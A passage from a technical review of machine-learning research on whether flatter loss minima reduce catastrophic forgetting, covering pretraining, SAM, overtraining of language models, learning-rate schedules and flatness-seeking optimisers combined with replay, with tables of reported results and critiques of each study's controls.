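Dropout could explain the mismatch. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that it leads a network to learn redundant features, which might preserve the first task regardless of the largest eigenvalue. Batches of 16 also give 16 times as many updates per epoch as batches of 256, so the stable first solution may have been better trained. The researchers concede that their techniques may reduce forgetting for reasons other than flatness.

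### Twenty tasks without a buffer

Mirzadeh and colleagues then compared the stable recipe with established methods on 20 tasks, with a single pass through each. The table gives the Split CIFAR-100 results in percent. Both replay methods stored one example per class.

| Method | Average accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 40.4 | 31 |
| Experience replay | 46.9 | 21 |
| A-GEM | 50.7 | 19 |
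| Stable recipe, no replay | 59.9 | 8 |
| All tasks trained together | 64.8 | – |

A training recipe that stored no examples beat replay by 13 points. The comparison favours the recipe, though, because the researchers chose its settings from 48 combinations, tried only four learning rates for replay, and ran replay without dropout or decay. When they added dropout and decay to replay on 20 tasks of rotated digits, accuracy rose from 69.2 to 78.2 percent. The recipe alone reached 70.8 percent, so replay and the recipe each contributed something the other did not.

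The decaying learning rate also limits displacement directly. It fell by a fifth after every task, so by the twentieth task it was only 1.4 percent of its initial value. A network that takes such small steps can't move far, whatever the shape of its minima. It might also learn the later tasks badly, but the table suggests that this effect was small here. Adding the forgetting back to the final accuracy gives a peak of about 68 percent per task with the stable recipe and 70 percent with plain training.

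The drawback was larger when other researchers, Mehta, Patil and colleagues (2023), repeated the method in *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning*. They trained on CIFAR-100 with several passes per task. On 20 tasks, the method raised average accuracy from 38.9 to 52.9 percent, but accuracy just after learning each task fell from 78.0 to 73.8 percent. On Split CIFAR-50, a five-task version, they started from a pretrained network. The method then reduced forgetting from 7.1 to 5.2 points but also lowered average accuracy from 86.3 to 84.1 percent, because the network learned each task less well.

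### Starting from a pretrained network

Mehta and colleagues mainly asked whether pretraining reduces forgetting, and whether it does so by leading to flatter minima. They compared networks that started from random weights with networks of the same design already trained on a large general dataset. For images they used ResNet-18, a common classifier, with ImageNet as the pretraining data. They removed 267 ImageNet classes that overlapped with CIFAR-100 so that pretraining would not cover the test categories. For text they used DistilBERT, a small language model. All the tests were task-incremental.

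They measured sharpness with Keskar and colleagues' search of random 100-dimensional subspaces. Each entry below gives the value for a random initialization, then for a pretrained one. The search covered a smaller region for text than for images, so sharpness can be compared only within a row.

| Benchmark | Sharpness | Forgetting | Accuracy just after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-50 | 2.3 → 0.2 | 23.7 → 7.1 | 66.4 → 93.4 |
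| Split CIFAR-100 | 2.3 → 0.1 | 39.1 → 13.8 | 78.0 → 95.8 |
| Five image datasets | 2.1 → 0.1 | 51.5 → 38.3 | 85.2 → 95.5 |
| Split YahooQA | 10.4 → 8.8 | 26.4 → 9.5 | 94.2 → 95.2 |
| Five text datasets | 32.7 → 28.3 | 36.7 → 16.7 | 73.6 → 77.7 |

Pretrained networks reached flatter minima and forgot less on every benchmark. Mehta and colleagues also plotted the first task's loss around the solutions and found that the weights of pretrained and randomly initialised networks had moved about the same distance. The distance moved therefore probably does not explain why pretrained networks forgot less.

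But forgetting didn't fall in proportion to sharpness. On Split CIFAR-100, sharpness fell by more than 90 percent and forgetting by 65 percent. On Split YahooQA, a benchmark for sorting questions by topic, sharpness fell by only 15 percent and forgetting by 64 percent. Flatness, at least by this measure, explains less of the drop in forgetting on YahooQA, which is the cleaner test of pretraining because both networks learned each task almost equally well.

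Better features are a plausible alternative explanation. A network that already has useful features for photographs or English sentences may not need to overwrite much to learn another task of the same kind. The results on the five image datasets fit this explanation. Those datasets range from handwritten digits to photographs of animals, and the pretrained network forgot 38 points on them even though its minima were about as flat as on Split CIFAR-100.

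Pretraining on more varied data, or using a larger model, did not always reduce forgetting. On five text datasets, BERT-Large forgot 10.2 points, while the much smaller DistilBERT forgot 16.7. On a harder sequence of 15 text tasks, BERT-Large forgot more than DistilBERT (23.4 points versus 18.8), though it learned each task much better and ended with higher average accuracy.

### Adding SAM to sequential training

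Mehta and colleagues next trained every task with SAM, which flattens each solution without changing the starting weights. The table gives sharpness and forgetting with and without SAM. None of these runs used replay.

| Benchmark and start | Sharpness | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-50, random | 2.3 → 0.7 | 23.7 → 15.0 |
| Split CIFAR-50, pretrained | 0.2 → 0.2 | 7.1 → 4.2 |
| Five image datasets, random | 2.1 → 0.7 | 51.5 → 40.6 |
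| Five image datasets, pretrained | 0.1 → 0.1 | 38.3 → 25.6 |

In randomly initialized models, SAM lowered both sharpness and forgetting, as expected if flatter minima reduce forgetting. In pretrained models, it lowered forgetting by a third or more without changing measured sharpness. When the researchers searched a larger region around the pretrained models' solutions, those found with SAM were slightly sharper than those found without it (0.3 versus 0.2 on the five image datasets, and 0.6 versus 0.4 on Split CIFAR-50).

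Either SAM reduces forgetting in some other way, or this measure misses the curvature that matters. The second is plausible because Peng and colleagues found that new tasks push the weights along a few steep directions, and a random subspace of 100 dimensions will rarely contain them. With SAM, accuracy just after learning each task rose slightly in both pretrained cases, so its gains did not come from learning less.

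The gains were smaller on text. SAM reduced forgetting in the pretrained DistilBERT from 16.7 to 13.9 points on five datasets and from 9.5 to 8.4 on Split YahooQA. Both differences are smaller than the variation between task orders.

### Flat and sharp starts with equal accuracy

To separate flatness from the benefits of pretraining, Mehta and colleagues pretrained two networks on a dataset of house numbers so that they differed mainly in curvature. They trained one with SAM and the other with an optimiser that takes much smaller steps along the 20 steepest directions and so tends to reach sharper minima. The flat network reached 92.0 percent accuracy and the sharp one 92.4 percent, but their largest eigenvalues were 338 and 1,417.

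They then trained each network on five tasks, each of which was to tell two handwritten digits apart, using 25 random sequences. With ordinary training on these tasks, average forgetting was 4.3 points from the flat start and 7.6 from the sharp one, and both networks learned each task to about 99 percent accuracy. The spread between sequences was large, so the difference is a little under two standard errors if we treat the two sets of runs as independent.

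This design controls for accuracy better than the comparison with random weights, but it tests a slightly different claim because the researchers measured curvature on the house numbers and forgetting on the handwritten digits. The result supports the bound only if a flat start leads to flat solutions on later tasks. Their loss maps suggest that it does, though each shows only a small slice of the weight space.

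Seeking flat minima directly on the later tasks was at least as effective. Training on the digit tasks with SAM led to 3.7 points of forgetting from the sharp starting point and 2.0 points from the flat one.

Another experiment used no pretraining. MetaInit rescales the random starting weights, using random inputs instead of real data, until a training step barely changes the gradient. On the same digit tasks, it cut forgetting from 17.6 to 9.8 points. Learned features can't explain this, since the network hadn't learned anything yet. But rescaling the starting weights can also change how far and how fast training moves them, and the experiment did not control for that. When SAM was used on these tasks, MetaInit made almost no difference.

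### Language models that train for too long

If flatness protects old abilities, longer pretraining might weaken that protection by making the solution sharper. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned snapshots of OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, to follow instructions. They tuned the learning rate separately for each snapshot.

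The unmodified model kept improving as it trained on more tokens (words or pieces of words). After fine-tuning, however, the snapshot from 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 percent lower than the one from 2.3 trillion on an instruction-following test, and about 2 percent lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

Later snapshots from a single run have had more training, but they also have a lower learning rate. Springer and colleagues therefore pretrained small models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. When they added random noise of the same size to each model's weights, loss on ordinary web text rose more in the models that had trained longer.

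The noise test isolates sensitivity better than any experiment with a second task. It moves every model's weights the same distance in a random direction, so differences in distance or fine-tuning learning rate can't explain the result. It doesn't measure sensitivity in the directions that real fine-tuning takes, but fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern.

Lowering the fine-tuning learning rate can offset the greater sensitivity, but the model may then learn the new task less well. When Springer and colleagues chose the learning rate that was best for the new task, longer pretraining eventually raised the loss on web text after fine-tuning for four of six datasets. For two of the six, it also worsened results on the new task.

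They explain the effect with a two-layer linear network that has $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs. Such a network learns its strongest features first and weaker ones later. When noise with standard deviation $\gamma$ disturbs every weight, learning one more feature of strength $\sigma$ changes the expected loss by about

$$-\sigma^2 + 2d\gamma^2\sigma$$

The first term is the benefit of learning the feature, and the second is the damage from adding another direction in which noise raises the loss. With $d = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the second term is $2\sigma$. A feature of strength 5 is worth learning because it lowers the loss by 25 and adds only 10 in damage. A feature of strength 1 is not, because it lowers the loss by 1 and adds 2. In this model, the network becomes more sensitive to noise because it has learned more, much as Fan and colleagues found sharper minima in networks trained on more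 images.

The effect may depend on how much training a model gets for its size. Springer and colleagues saw no overtraining in models with 7 billion weights after up to 3 trillion tokens. But those models were trained on at most about 430 tokens per weight, while OLMo-1B began to get worse at about 2,500.

### The learning rate before and after the task shift

A falling learning rate can itself make a solution sharper. In a valley with curvature $\lambda$, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The weights settle only if this number lies between −1 and 1, which requires

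$$\lambda < \frac{2}{\eta}$$

A learning rate of 0.01 rules out valleys with a curvature above 200, while a rate of 0.001 allows curvatures up to 2,000. In practice, sharpness often rises to this limit during training. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute overtraining to this process. Pretraining usually ends with a low learning rate, which lets the model move into sharper regions. They note that nobody has proved that language models follow the same rule, because their optimisers adjust each weight's step size and use only a small part of the data at a time.

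The learning rate has the opposite effect during fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four language models, each with about a billion weights, at a range of learning rates. Among models with the same fine-tuning loss, those trained at higher rates had lost more of their general abilities, and their internal features had rotated further from those of the original model.

The reason appears to be that large steps lower the loss less for the same change in features. Along each update, the features changed roughly in proportion to the step size, but the fine-tuning loss fell more and more slowly. For example, if a step of size $s$ lowers the loss by $s - s^2/2$, a step of 0.1 lowers it by 0.095 and a step of 1 lowers it by 0.5. The large steps would then change the features nearly twice as much for the same total reduction in loss.

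Rofin and colleagues argue that the size of the weight changes does not trivially explain the extra forgetting, because models with the same supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss have moved equally far "with respect to the SFT objective". But models can reach the same loss after moving different distances in weight space. Those trained with higher learning rates may have moved farther, which would explain at least part of the extra forgetting.

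A high learning rate therefore seems to help before the task shift and hurt after it. The stable recipe's success is consistent with both effects.

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion weights at a constant learning rate after a short warm-up, leaving out the usual final drop. These models ended pretraining with a higher loss than the best conventional ones, but after fine-tuning they scored 0.3 points higher at 1 billion weights and 1.1 points higher at 8 billion. Measurements of the loss landscape also showed that they were in flatter regions.

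These gains at a larger scale are encouraging, but they aren't a measure of forgetting. Yano and colleagues averaged tests of instruction-following, general knowledge and truthfulness after fine-tuning, so a higher score could reflect better learning of the new task. A constant learning rate also leaves the weights less settled at the end of pretraining. Fine-tuning at a low rate may let them settle, which would improve the model even if flatness gave no protection against forgetting.

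### Pretraining with SAM

In May 2026, Watts and colleagues published the most thorough test so far, with more than 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning runs. They pretrained language models with 20, 60 and 150 million weights on 4 to 192 billion tokens, using either SAM or AdamW, the standard optimiser for such models. They then fine-tuned the models on five datasets of code, mathematics, instructions and music, and measured forgetting as the rise in loss on held-out pretraining text.

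They fine-tuned each model with many learning rates, rather than comparing single runs, and recorded the least forgetting at each level of success on the new task. This prevents a model from looking good merely because it learned less, and lets each model use its best learning rate.

After a 60-million-parameter model was pretrained on 192 billion tokens, training it on code raised its loss on old text by about 0.5 if the pretraining used AdamW and 0.1 if it used SAM, compared at the same loss on code. This 80 percent reduction is the largest reported. SAM helped least on Tülu-3, an instruction dataset that is probably closer to the pretraining text. Its advantage on code grew with the number of pretraining tokens, as we would expect if SAM counteracts overtraining.

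Models trained with SAM forgot less than those trained with AdamW even when Watts and colleagues compared models with the same pretraining loss. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the SAM models forgot less only because they had learned less, since stopping AdamW early would also reduce sensitivity. On three of the datasets, the AdamW models became more fragile once their pretraining loss fell to about 3.43, while the SAM models did not. However, models with equal loss can still have different features.

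Two changes to the learning rate gave similar benefits without SAM. Higher peak rates reduced forgetting, even at ten times the rate that gave the best pretraining loss. Shortening the decay at the end of training also reduced forgetting, which was lowest when the decay covered only the last 5 percent of training, the shortest period tested, although a 20 percent decay gave the best pretraining loss. Since these methods work differently from SAM, flatness is a more plausible common cause than some peculiarity of SAM's update.

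Pretraining with SAM also added to the benefit of elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method used during fine-tuning that penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier data. When Watts and colleagues used EWC to fine-tune on code and on music, models pretrained with SAM still had the better balance between learning and forgetting.

### A model with a billion weights

SAM doubles the compute per training step, a serious drawback in pretraining. Watts and colleagues found that using SAM only for the last 10 percent of training, while the learning rate falls, kept much of the benefit in a 60-million-parameter model. They then took OLMo-2-1B, which had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 50 billion with either SAM or the usual optimiser. The SAM version averaged 42.9 percent on ten standard tests, and the other version averaged 43.2 percent.

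After fine-tuning on MetaMath, a set of mathematics problems, the SAM version lost 31 percent less of its test performance at the same loss on the new data. The reduction was 22 percent with StackMathQA, another mathematics dataset, and 35 percent with Tülu-3. There was no gain with MusicPile, which had shown some of the largest gains in the small models, so small-scale results may not predict which fine-tuning data will benefit.

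The researchers also rounded the weights to 4 bits, a common way to make models cheaper to run. Average performance fell by 4.3 points for the usual version and by 2.6 for the SAM version, both measured from 43.2 percent. About four-fifths of this difference comes from one of the ten tests, GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The usual version fell from 44.0 to 21.6 percent on this test, and the SAM version from 42.5 to 35.2. Across the other nine tests, the SAM version lost only about 17 percent less than the usual version.

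### Curvature along the path of fine-tuning

Fewer lost abilities would be stronger evidence for the flatness argument if curvature had also fallen in the direction in which fine-tuning moved the weights. Watts and colleagues measured this curvature for the 60-million-weight models fine-tuned on code, dividing $\Delta w^\top H \Delta w$ by $\|\Delta w\|^2$ to get a value per unit of squared distance. It rose with longer pretraining but was consistently lower after SAM. Higher peak learning rates also lowered it.

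They conclude that SAM works by flattening the model along this path, not by shortening it. The measurements used the same fine-tuning learning rate for both optimisers, so the distances were probably similar, but reporting the distances would strengthen the argument. The path also depends partly on the pretraining optimiser. A model pretrained with SAM may have lower curvature along its path because it is flatter in general, or because fine-tuning takes it in a different direction.

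They then compared the actual loss after fine-tuning with the prediction of the quadratic formula, the second-order expansion behind the bound. The formula usually overestimated the loss. It was accurate at low fine-tuning learning rates and after little pretraining, and more accurate for SAM's models than for AdamW's. Lower curvature therefore lowers a rough upper limit on forgetting. But this limit was loosest for AdamW's models after long pretraining, where SAM had its largest advantage, so the formula can't be used to tell how much of that advantage came from curvature.

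Testing with random noise avoids the problem of differing paths. Watts and colleagues scaled the noise to the size of each layer's weights, which also reduces the effect of rescaling, and SAM's models again lost less. Because random noise mostly misses the steepest directions, this result shows that the models are less sensitive on average, not that they are protected along the path of fine-tuning. The two tests agree despite having different weaknesses, so they are better evidence for flatness than the 2020 recipe or the comparison between pretrained and random weights.

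## Trials of flatness-seeking training combined with replay

When Watts and colleagues pretrained language models with SAM, they still had the data that the models might later forget. During replay, only the buffer and the new data are available, so an optimiser may flatten the loss on the stored examples without flattening it on the rest of the old task. Several groups have added a flatness-seeking step to replay, often because they expected it to reduce overfitting. Accuracy usually rose, typically by one to three percentage points, but the trials rarely show why.

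### Gradient projection with a flattening step

Gradient projection memory (GPM) protects old tasks by blocking weight updates in the directions that matter to them. The more directions it blocks, the harder it becomes to learn a new task. *Flattening Sharpness for Dynamic Gradient Projection Memory Benefits Continual Learning* proposes FS-DGPM, which relaxes the block and adds a flattening step. The method passes some stored examples through the network, finds the few directions that account for nearly all of each layer's inputs, and gives each of them an importance of 1.

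1. Compute the gradient on a new batch, keep only the part along the protected directions, and move the weights uphill along it.
2. At that raised point, compute the gradient on the new batch and a buffer batch together.
3. Lower the importance of a protected direction if the two gradients agree along it, and raise it if they conflict.
4. Return to the original weights and apply the joint gradient, after removing a share of it along each protected direction equal to that direction's importance.

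If a direction's importance has fallen to 0.2, the update keeps 80 percent of the gradient along it. The uphill step therefore tests the loss in the directions that the relaxed block allows. *Data Augmented Flatness-Aware Gradient Projection for Continual Learning* (2023) supports this choice, reporting that a non-flat loss surface leads to forgetting once the block is relaxed.

The flattening step itself seems to add little. In *Make Continual Learning Stronger via C-Flat*, Bian, Li and colleagues (2024) report an accuracy of 72.66 percent for DGPM, which has the relaxed block but no flattening, and 73.14 percent for FS-DGPM, which has both. When they replaced the flattening step with their optimiser, C-Flat, accuracy rose to 73.72 percent. Adding C-Flat to DGPM should give nearly the same method, but it scored only 73.01 percent. The unexplained 0.7-point gap between these two C-Flat results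 is larger than the 0.5 points that the original flattening step added to DGPM.

### Experience replay with SAM

Li and Tang (2024), in *MGSER-SAM*, argue that minimising the average loss on new and stored examples can lead to poor minima that overfit, and that a flatter loss should improve generalisation. Their simplest method, ER-SAM, applies SAM's two-step update to experience replay (ER). It computes both gradients on the joint loss of a new batch and a buffer batch of the same size, so it measures sharpness on new and stored examples together. It takes about twice as much computation as ER.

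Li and Tang also added SAM to DER++, which stores the network's earlier outputs along with the labels. The table shows how many percentage points SAM added to average accuracy with 400, 1,000 and 2,000 stored examples. The two MNIST benchmarks are domain-incremental and the other three are class-incremental. Each figure is the difference between two averages over five seeds, and Li and Tang don't report the spread across seeds.

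| Benchmark | ER, 400 | ER, 1,000 | ER, 2,000 | DER++, 400 | DER++, 1,000 | DER++, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | +8.3 | +6.5 | +6.1 | +0.6 | +3.2 | +3.4 |
| Rotated MNIST | +4.8 | +3.6 | +3.2 | +3.7 | +3.4 | +2.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | −7.8 | −0.9 | −3.8 | −7.0 | +1.1 | +3.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +2.8 | +4.9 | +1.7 | +3.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | −0.1 | +0.7 | −0.2 | +3.3 | +2.1 | +0.7 |

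SAM helped on both MNIST benchmarks, where every task has the same ten labels. On CIFAR-10, it lowered ER's accuracy at every buffer size. With 400 stored images, accuracy also fell in the task-incremental setting, from 92.6 to 86.6 percent, so a worse balance between old and new classes can't fully explain the drop.

Li and Tang suspect that the new and stored examples need different uphill directions. If the gradient is (1, 0) for the new batch and (0, 0.1) for a nearly memorised buffer batch, the joint uphill step goes ten times further in the new batch's direction than in the buffer's, so it hardly tests the old task's loss.

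Their full method, MGSER-SAM, stores earlier outputs as DER++ does and adds an ordinary buffer gradient, computed at the original weights:

$$g = \nabla\big(L_{\text{new}} + L_{\text{buffer}}\big)(w + d) \;+\; \nabla L_{\text{buffer}}(w)$$

where $d$ is the uphill step. They report that this improves on ER's accuracy by 24.4 percent. That is a relative gain, from 63.1 to 78.5 percent on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 stored images, or 15.4 points. Most of it has nothing to do with flatness. Storing earlier outputs adds 11.6 points, SAM adds 1.1, and the extra buffer gradient adds 2.8. The extra gradient also counts the buffer loss twice, so even its contribution may come from giving old tasks more weight.

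### Does SAM help more with a smaller buffer?

If SAM works by reducing buffer overfitting, it should help most when the buffer is small. With ER, its gains on both MNIST benchmarks do grow as the buffer shrinks, but a smaller buffer also leaves more room for improvement. Relative to the room available, SAM did no better with the smallest buffer on Permuted MNIST. Training on all the tasks together gave 94.3 percent, and SAM closed 39 percent of the gap between ER and that figure with 400 stored examples, 41 percent with 1,000 and 43 percent with 2,000.

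The results on Tiny ImageNet with DER++ fit the overfitting account better. As the buffer grows, the gain shrinks from 3.3 to 0.7 points, and from 5.9 to 0.3 in the task-incremental setting. Both gains shrink faster than the room for improvement does. CIFAR-10 with DER++ shows the opposite pattern, with a loss of 7.0 points at the smallest buffer size and a gain of 3.1 at the largest.

FS-DGPM also had a larger lead over ER with small buffers when tested on CIFAR-100 with 100, 500 and 1,000 stored images. Its designers credit this to how it turns stored examples into protected directions, which is a different mechanism from flattening. Li and Tang don't compare accuracy on stored and fresh examples, so we can't tell whether SAM reduced memorisation even where the pattern fits.

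### C-Flat and its penalty on nearby gradients

SAM looks for weights where the highest nearby loss is low. That can favour a sharp valley over a flat one if the sharp valley is deep enough. C-Flat therefore adds a penalty on the largest gradient within the same distance $\rho$:

$$\min_w \; \max_{\|d\| \le \rho} L(w+d) \;+\; \lambda \rho \max_{\|d\| \le \rho} \|\nabla L(w+d)\|$$

For example, let $\rho = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$. Valley A has a loss of 0 at the bottom and a curvature of 100, while valley B has a loss of 0.6 at the bottom and a curvature of 2. The highest nearby loss is 0.50 in A and 0.61 in B, so SAM's objective is lower in A. C-Flat's gradient penalty adds 0.2 to A and 0.004 to B, which brings the totals to 0.70 and 0.614, so its objective is lower in B.

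At the bottom of a valley with curvature $a$, C-Flat and SAM measure essentially the same kind of flatness. SAM's objective includes a rise in loss of $\tfrac12 a\rho^2$. C-Flat adds $\lambda$ times the largest nearby gradient times $\rho$, or $\lambda a\rho^2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, this is equivalent to making SAM's sharpness term 40 percent larger. The two methods can differ more away from a minimum, or where the loss isn't quadratic.

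Each update has four steps.

1. Draw a batch from the new data and stored examples mixed together, and compute the gradient.
2. Move uphill on the loss, as in SAM, and compute the gradient there.
3. From the original weights, move in the direction in which the gradient's length grows fastest, and compute the gradient of that length there.
4. Return to the original weights and apply the result of step 2 plus $\lambda$ times the result of step 3.

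C-Flat measures sharpness on a mixture of new and stored images, so it mostly reflects sharpness on the new task. With 5,000 new CIFAR-100 images and at most 2,000 stored ones, the buffer supplies no more than 29 percent of each batch on average.

Bian and colleagues added C-Flat to seven class-incremental methods and tested each in six settings. Accuracy rose in 39 of the 42 comparisons, stayed the same in one and fell in two. The average gain per setting was between 0.6 and 1.3 points. They report no error bars. Unlike most of the trials so far, they average the accuracy after every task, so learning the first task better raises the score even before anything can be forgotten.

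### Flattening only when the gradient is large

C-Flat processed about 940 images per second in one test, compared with 2,700 for ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD). C-Flat++ (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) saves time by using C-Flat for only about a quarter of the updates.

1. Compute the batch gradient and square its length.
2. Compare the result with a threshold that rises during training and adapts to recent gradients.
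3. Make a C-Flat update if the threshold is exceeded, and an ordinary update otherwise.

The paper also repeats the C-Flat trials with three to five random seeds and adds two datasets. C-Flat raised accuracy in 52 of 56 comparisons and lowered it in the other four. C-Flat++ raised and lowered accuracy in the same comparisons, with slightly smaller gains on average. The comparisons share datasets and code, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a regular pattern.

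Individual results are much less reliable. In one ImageNet-100 setting, C-Flat lowered the accuracy of plain replay by 0.3 points in the 2024 paper and raised it by 3.2 in the 2025 paper. In the same setting, C-Flat's effect on WA, a replay method that corrects the bias towards new classes, changed from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 1.0.

C-Flat also helped more when used for the last quarter of the updates than for the first. Accuracy after the last task was 57.4 percent with SGD alone, 57.6 percent with C-Flat for the first quarter, 58.6 percent with C-Flat for the last quarter, and 60.2 percent with C-Flat throughout. Late flattening should work better than early flattening if the flatness of the final solution matters, because ordinary updates can undo early flattening.

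### Separating the noise from the shared gradient

The gradient of a single batch has one part shared with the whole training set and another specific to that batch. SAM moves uphill along both. *Beyond Sharpness* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) proposes FLAD, which removes much of the shared part.

1. Draw a batch from the new and stored examples, compute its gradient, and add it to a running average of recent gradients.
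2. Subtract a fixed fraction of that average from the batch gradient, move uphill along what is left, and compute the gradient there.
3. Do the same with C-Flat's second uphill step, using another running average.
4. Return to the original weights and apply the two results together, as in C-Flat.

Subtracting 0.9 of the running average (3, 0) from the batch gradient (4, 1) changes the uphill direction from (4, 1) to (1.3, 1). Much more of the uphill step then comes from what is specific to the batch.

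Chen and colleagues first compared directions in training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without a sequence of tasks. In C-Flat's second uphill step, using only the batch-specific part gave the highest accuracy, and using only the shared part lowered it. This is some evidence against the idea that flattening the full training loss helps, because the shared part is the better guide to that loss. It fits Foret and colleagues' finding that SAM works better when it measures sharpness on small groups of examples.

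In January 2026, they reported results for FLAD and earlier optimisers with six class-incremental methods. The next table gives the average accuracy (%) of plain replay after the last task, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| Benchmark | SGD | SAM | C-Flat | FLAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 41.7 ± 3.6 | 42.6 ± 4.3 | 42.3 ± 2.9 | 43.1 ± 4.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | 33.6 ± 0.4 | 35.0 ± 0.5 | 34.4 ± 0.4 | 34.4 ± 0.1 |
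| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 29.1 ± 1.3 | 31.3 ± 2.1 | 31.1 ± 1.9 | 31.7 ± 1.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 8 tasks | 19.1 ± 1.2 | 21.2 ± 0.6 | 22.3 ± 0.2 | 22.9 ± 0.8 |

All three flatness-seeking optimisers beat SGD on every benchmark, but the differences between them are mostly within the variation between runs. FLAD's gain of 2.7 points on ten CIFAR-100 tasks is a little over two standard errors if we treat the runs as independent.

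These runs are also an independent check on C-Flat, although the designers of a rival optimiser carried them out. On ten CIFAR-100 tasks, C-Flat raised plain replay's accuracy from 49.9 to 51.2 percent, averaged over measurements taken after each task. The C-Flat++ paper reports the same 1.3-point gain, from 58.1 to 59.4 percent, although its baseline is about 8 points higher.

C-Flat improved on SGD less reliably with the other methods. Across all six methods, its final accuracy was higher than SGD's in 17 of 24 comparisons, equal in one and lower in six. Three of those six were among the four comparisons with WA. SAM's final accuracy was lower than SGD's in four comparisons, and FLAD's was lower in two.

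### Preparing a flat region for the next task

In *Create and Find Flatness*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) try to make the solution flat before the next task arrives. They apply a version of SAM to the current task's training loss, scaling each weight's uphill step to the size of the weight. On the next task, they penalise changes to weights that mattered before and keep every weight within a fixed range of its old value.

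The experiments used BERT, a language model, trained on sequences of five text classification tasks. Replay alone reached 72.6 percent accuracy, and adding the SAM step raised it to 74.3. Adding the penalty and the limit on weight changes as well raised it to 76.4. F2M, an earlier method that looks for a flat region only on the first task and then keeps the weights near it, reached 73.4 percent with replay. Looking for flat regions on every task may therefore be better than doing so only on the first, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

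### Comparing the gains

The next table compares training with and without the flattening step, leaving out the other parts of each method where possible. Accuracies are in percent. The C-Flat and C-Flat++ figures are averages of the accuracy after each task, and the others are final accuracies. Standard deviations (±) are shown where the papers report them.

| Flattening step added | Data used to measure sharpness | Benchmark and stored examples | Accuracy without → with |
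|---|---|---|---|
| FS, to DGPM | New batch for the uphill step, then new and buffer batches | Not named | 72.66 → 73.14 |
| SAM, to ER | New and buffer batches | CIFAR-10, 400 | 55.51 → 47.73 |
| SAM, to ER | New and buffer batches | Permuted MNIST, 400 | 73.02 → 81.28 |
| C-Flat, to replay | New and stored data mixed | CIFAR-100, 2,000 | 58.09 ± 0.62 → 59.42 ± 0.75 |
| C-Flat++, to replay | New and stored data mixed | CIFAR-100, 2,000 | 58.09 ± 0.62 → 59.45 ± 0.84 |
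| FLAD, to replay | New and stored data mixed | CIFAR-100, number not given | 29.07 ± 1.30 → 31.74 ± 1.69 |
| SAM variant, to replay | Current task | Text, number not given | 72.63 → 74.31 |

None of these methods measures sharpness on the buffer alone. An improvement could therefore come from a flatter loss on the new task, even if the model memorises the stored examples just as thoroughly.

### Whether SGD had an equal chance

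A flatness-seeking optimiser needs more computation per update, so a fair comparison should give SGD the same total computation. Foret and colleagues did this in their trials on single datasets by letting ordinary training run for twice as many epochs. In replay, doubling the epochs also doubles the repetitions of each stored example, which can itself affect the results. It would be fairer to try several lengths of training for each optimiser, up to the same total computing time, and compare the best results.

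Li and Tang used the same hyperparameters for every method on a given benchmark, so they didn't tune the methods individually, with or without SAM. SAM's uphill distance may have been too large for CIFAR-10, so even the drop of 7.8 points might be avoidable. On Split MNIST, DER++ scored about 10 points below plain ER with 1,000 or 2,000 stored examples, and adding SAM raised it by almost 11. SAM may have made up for poor tuning of DER++ in that case.

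Chen and colleagues gave SGD a different recipe from the other optimisers:

| Setting | SGD | Flatness-seeking optimisers |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 200 | 170 |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |
| First drop in learning rate | 30% of the way through | About 45% of the way through |

The flatness-seeking optimisers therefore kept a high learning rate for longer, which can itself lead to flatter minima and less forgetting. Any of these differences could explain part of the gain over SGD. Comparing SAM, C-Flat and FLAD with one another is fairer because they share a training recipe, though Chen and colleagues tuned one of FLAD's settings on validation data.

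Bian and colleagues come closest to matching computing time. On five CIFAR-100 tasks with plain replay, they used C-Flat for a fifth of the updates and trained for about 60 percent of the usual epochs. This gave higher accuracy than full-length SGD in slightly less time. Extra computation can't explain that result, but shorter training might, since it repeats the stored examples less often and gives the weights less time to move away from the old solution. Running SGD for the same reduced number of epochs would separate the effect of C-Flat from that of shorter training.

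The same control would help interpret the FLAD result. Chen and colleagues found that 20 epochs with FLAD gave higher accuracy than 200 epochs with SGD, SAM or GAM (which penalises only the largest nearby gradient). This could mean FLAD is very efficient, or that 200 epochs is too long for this task.

### Whether flatness produced the gains

C-Flat produced flatter solutions. Bian and colleagues measured the Hessian while training MEMO on ten CIFAR-100 tasks. MEMO stores examples and adds new layers for each task. The C-Flat++ paper adds its own optimiser to the comparison. The table combines the Hessian measurements, taken at epoch 150, with the accuracy averaged after every task.

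| Optimiser | Largest eigenvalue | Trace | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 21.1 | 321 | 68.5 ± 1.7 |
| C-Flat | 6.3 | 97 | 69.5 ± 1.3 |
| C-Flat++ | 2.6 | 86 | 69.0 ± 1.4 |

C-Flat++'s largest eigenvalue was less than half of C-Flat's, but its accuracy was half a point lower. That difference is well within the variation between runs, so the extra flatness had no clear effect on accuracy. SGD's solution was the sharpest and the least accurate, as expected if flatness helps, but three optimisers are too few to establish a relationship between flatness and accuracy.

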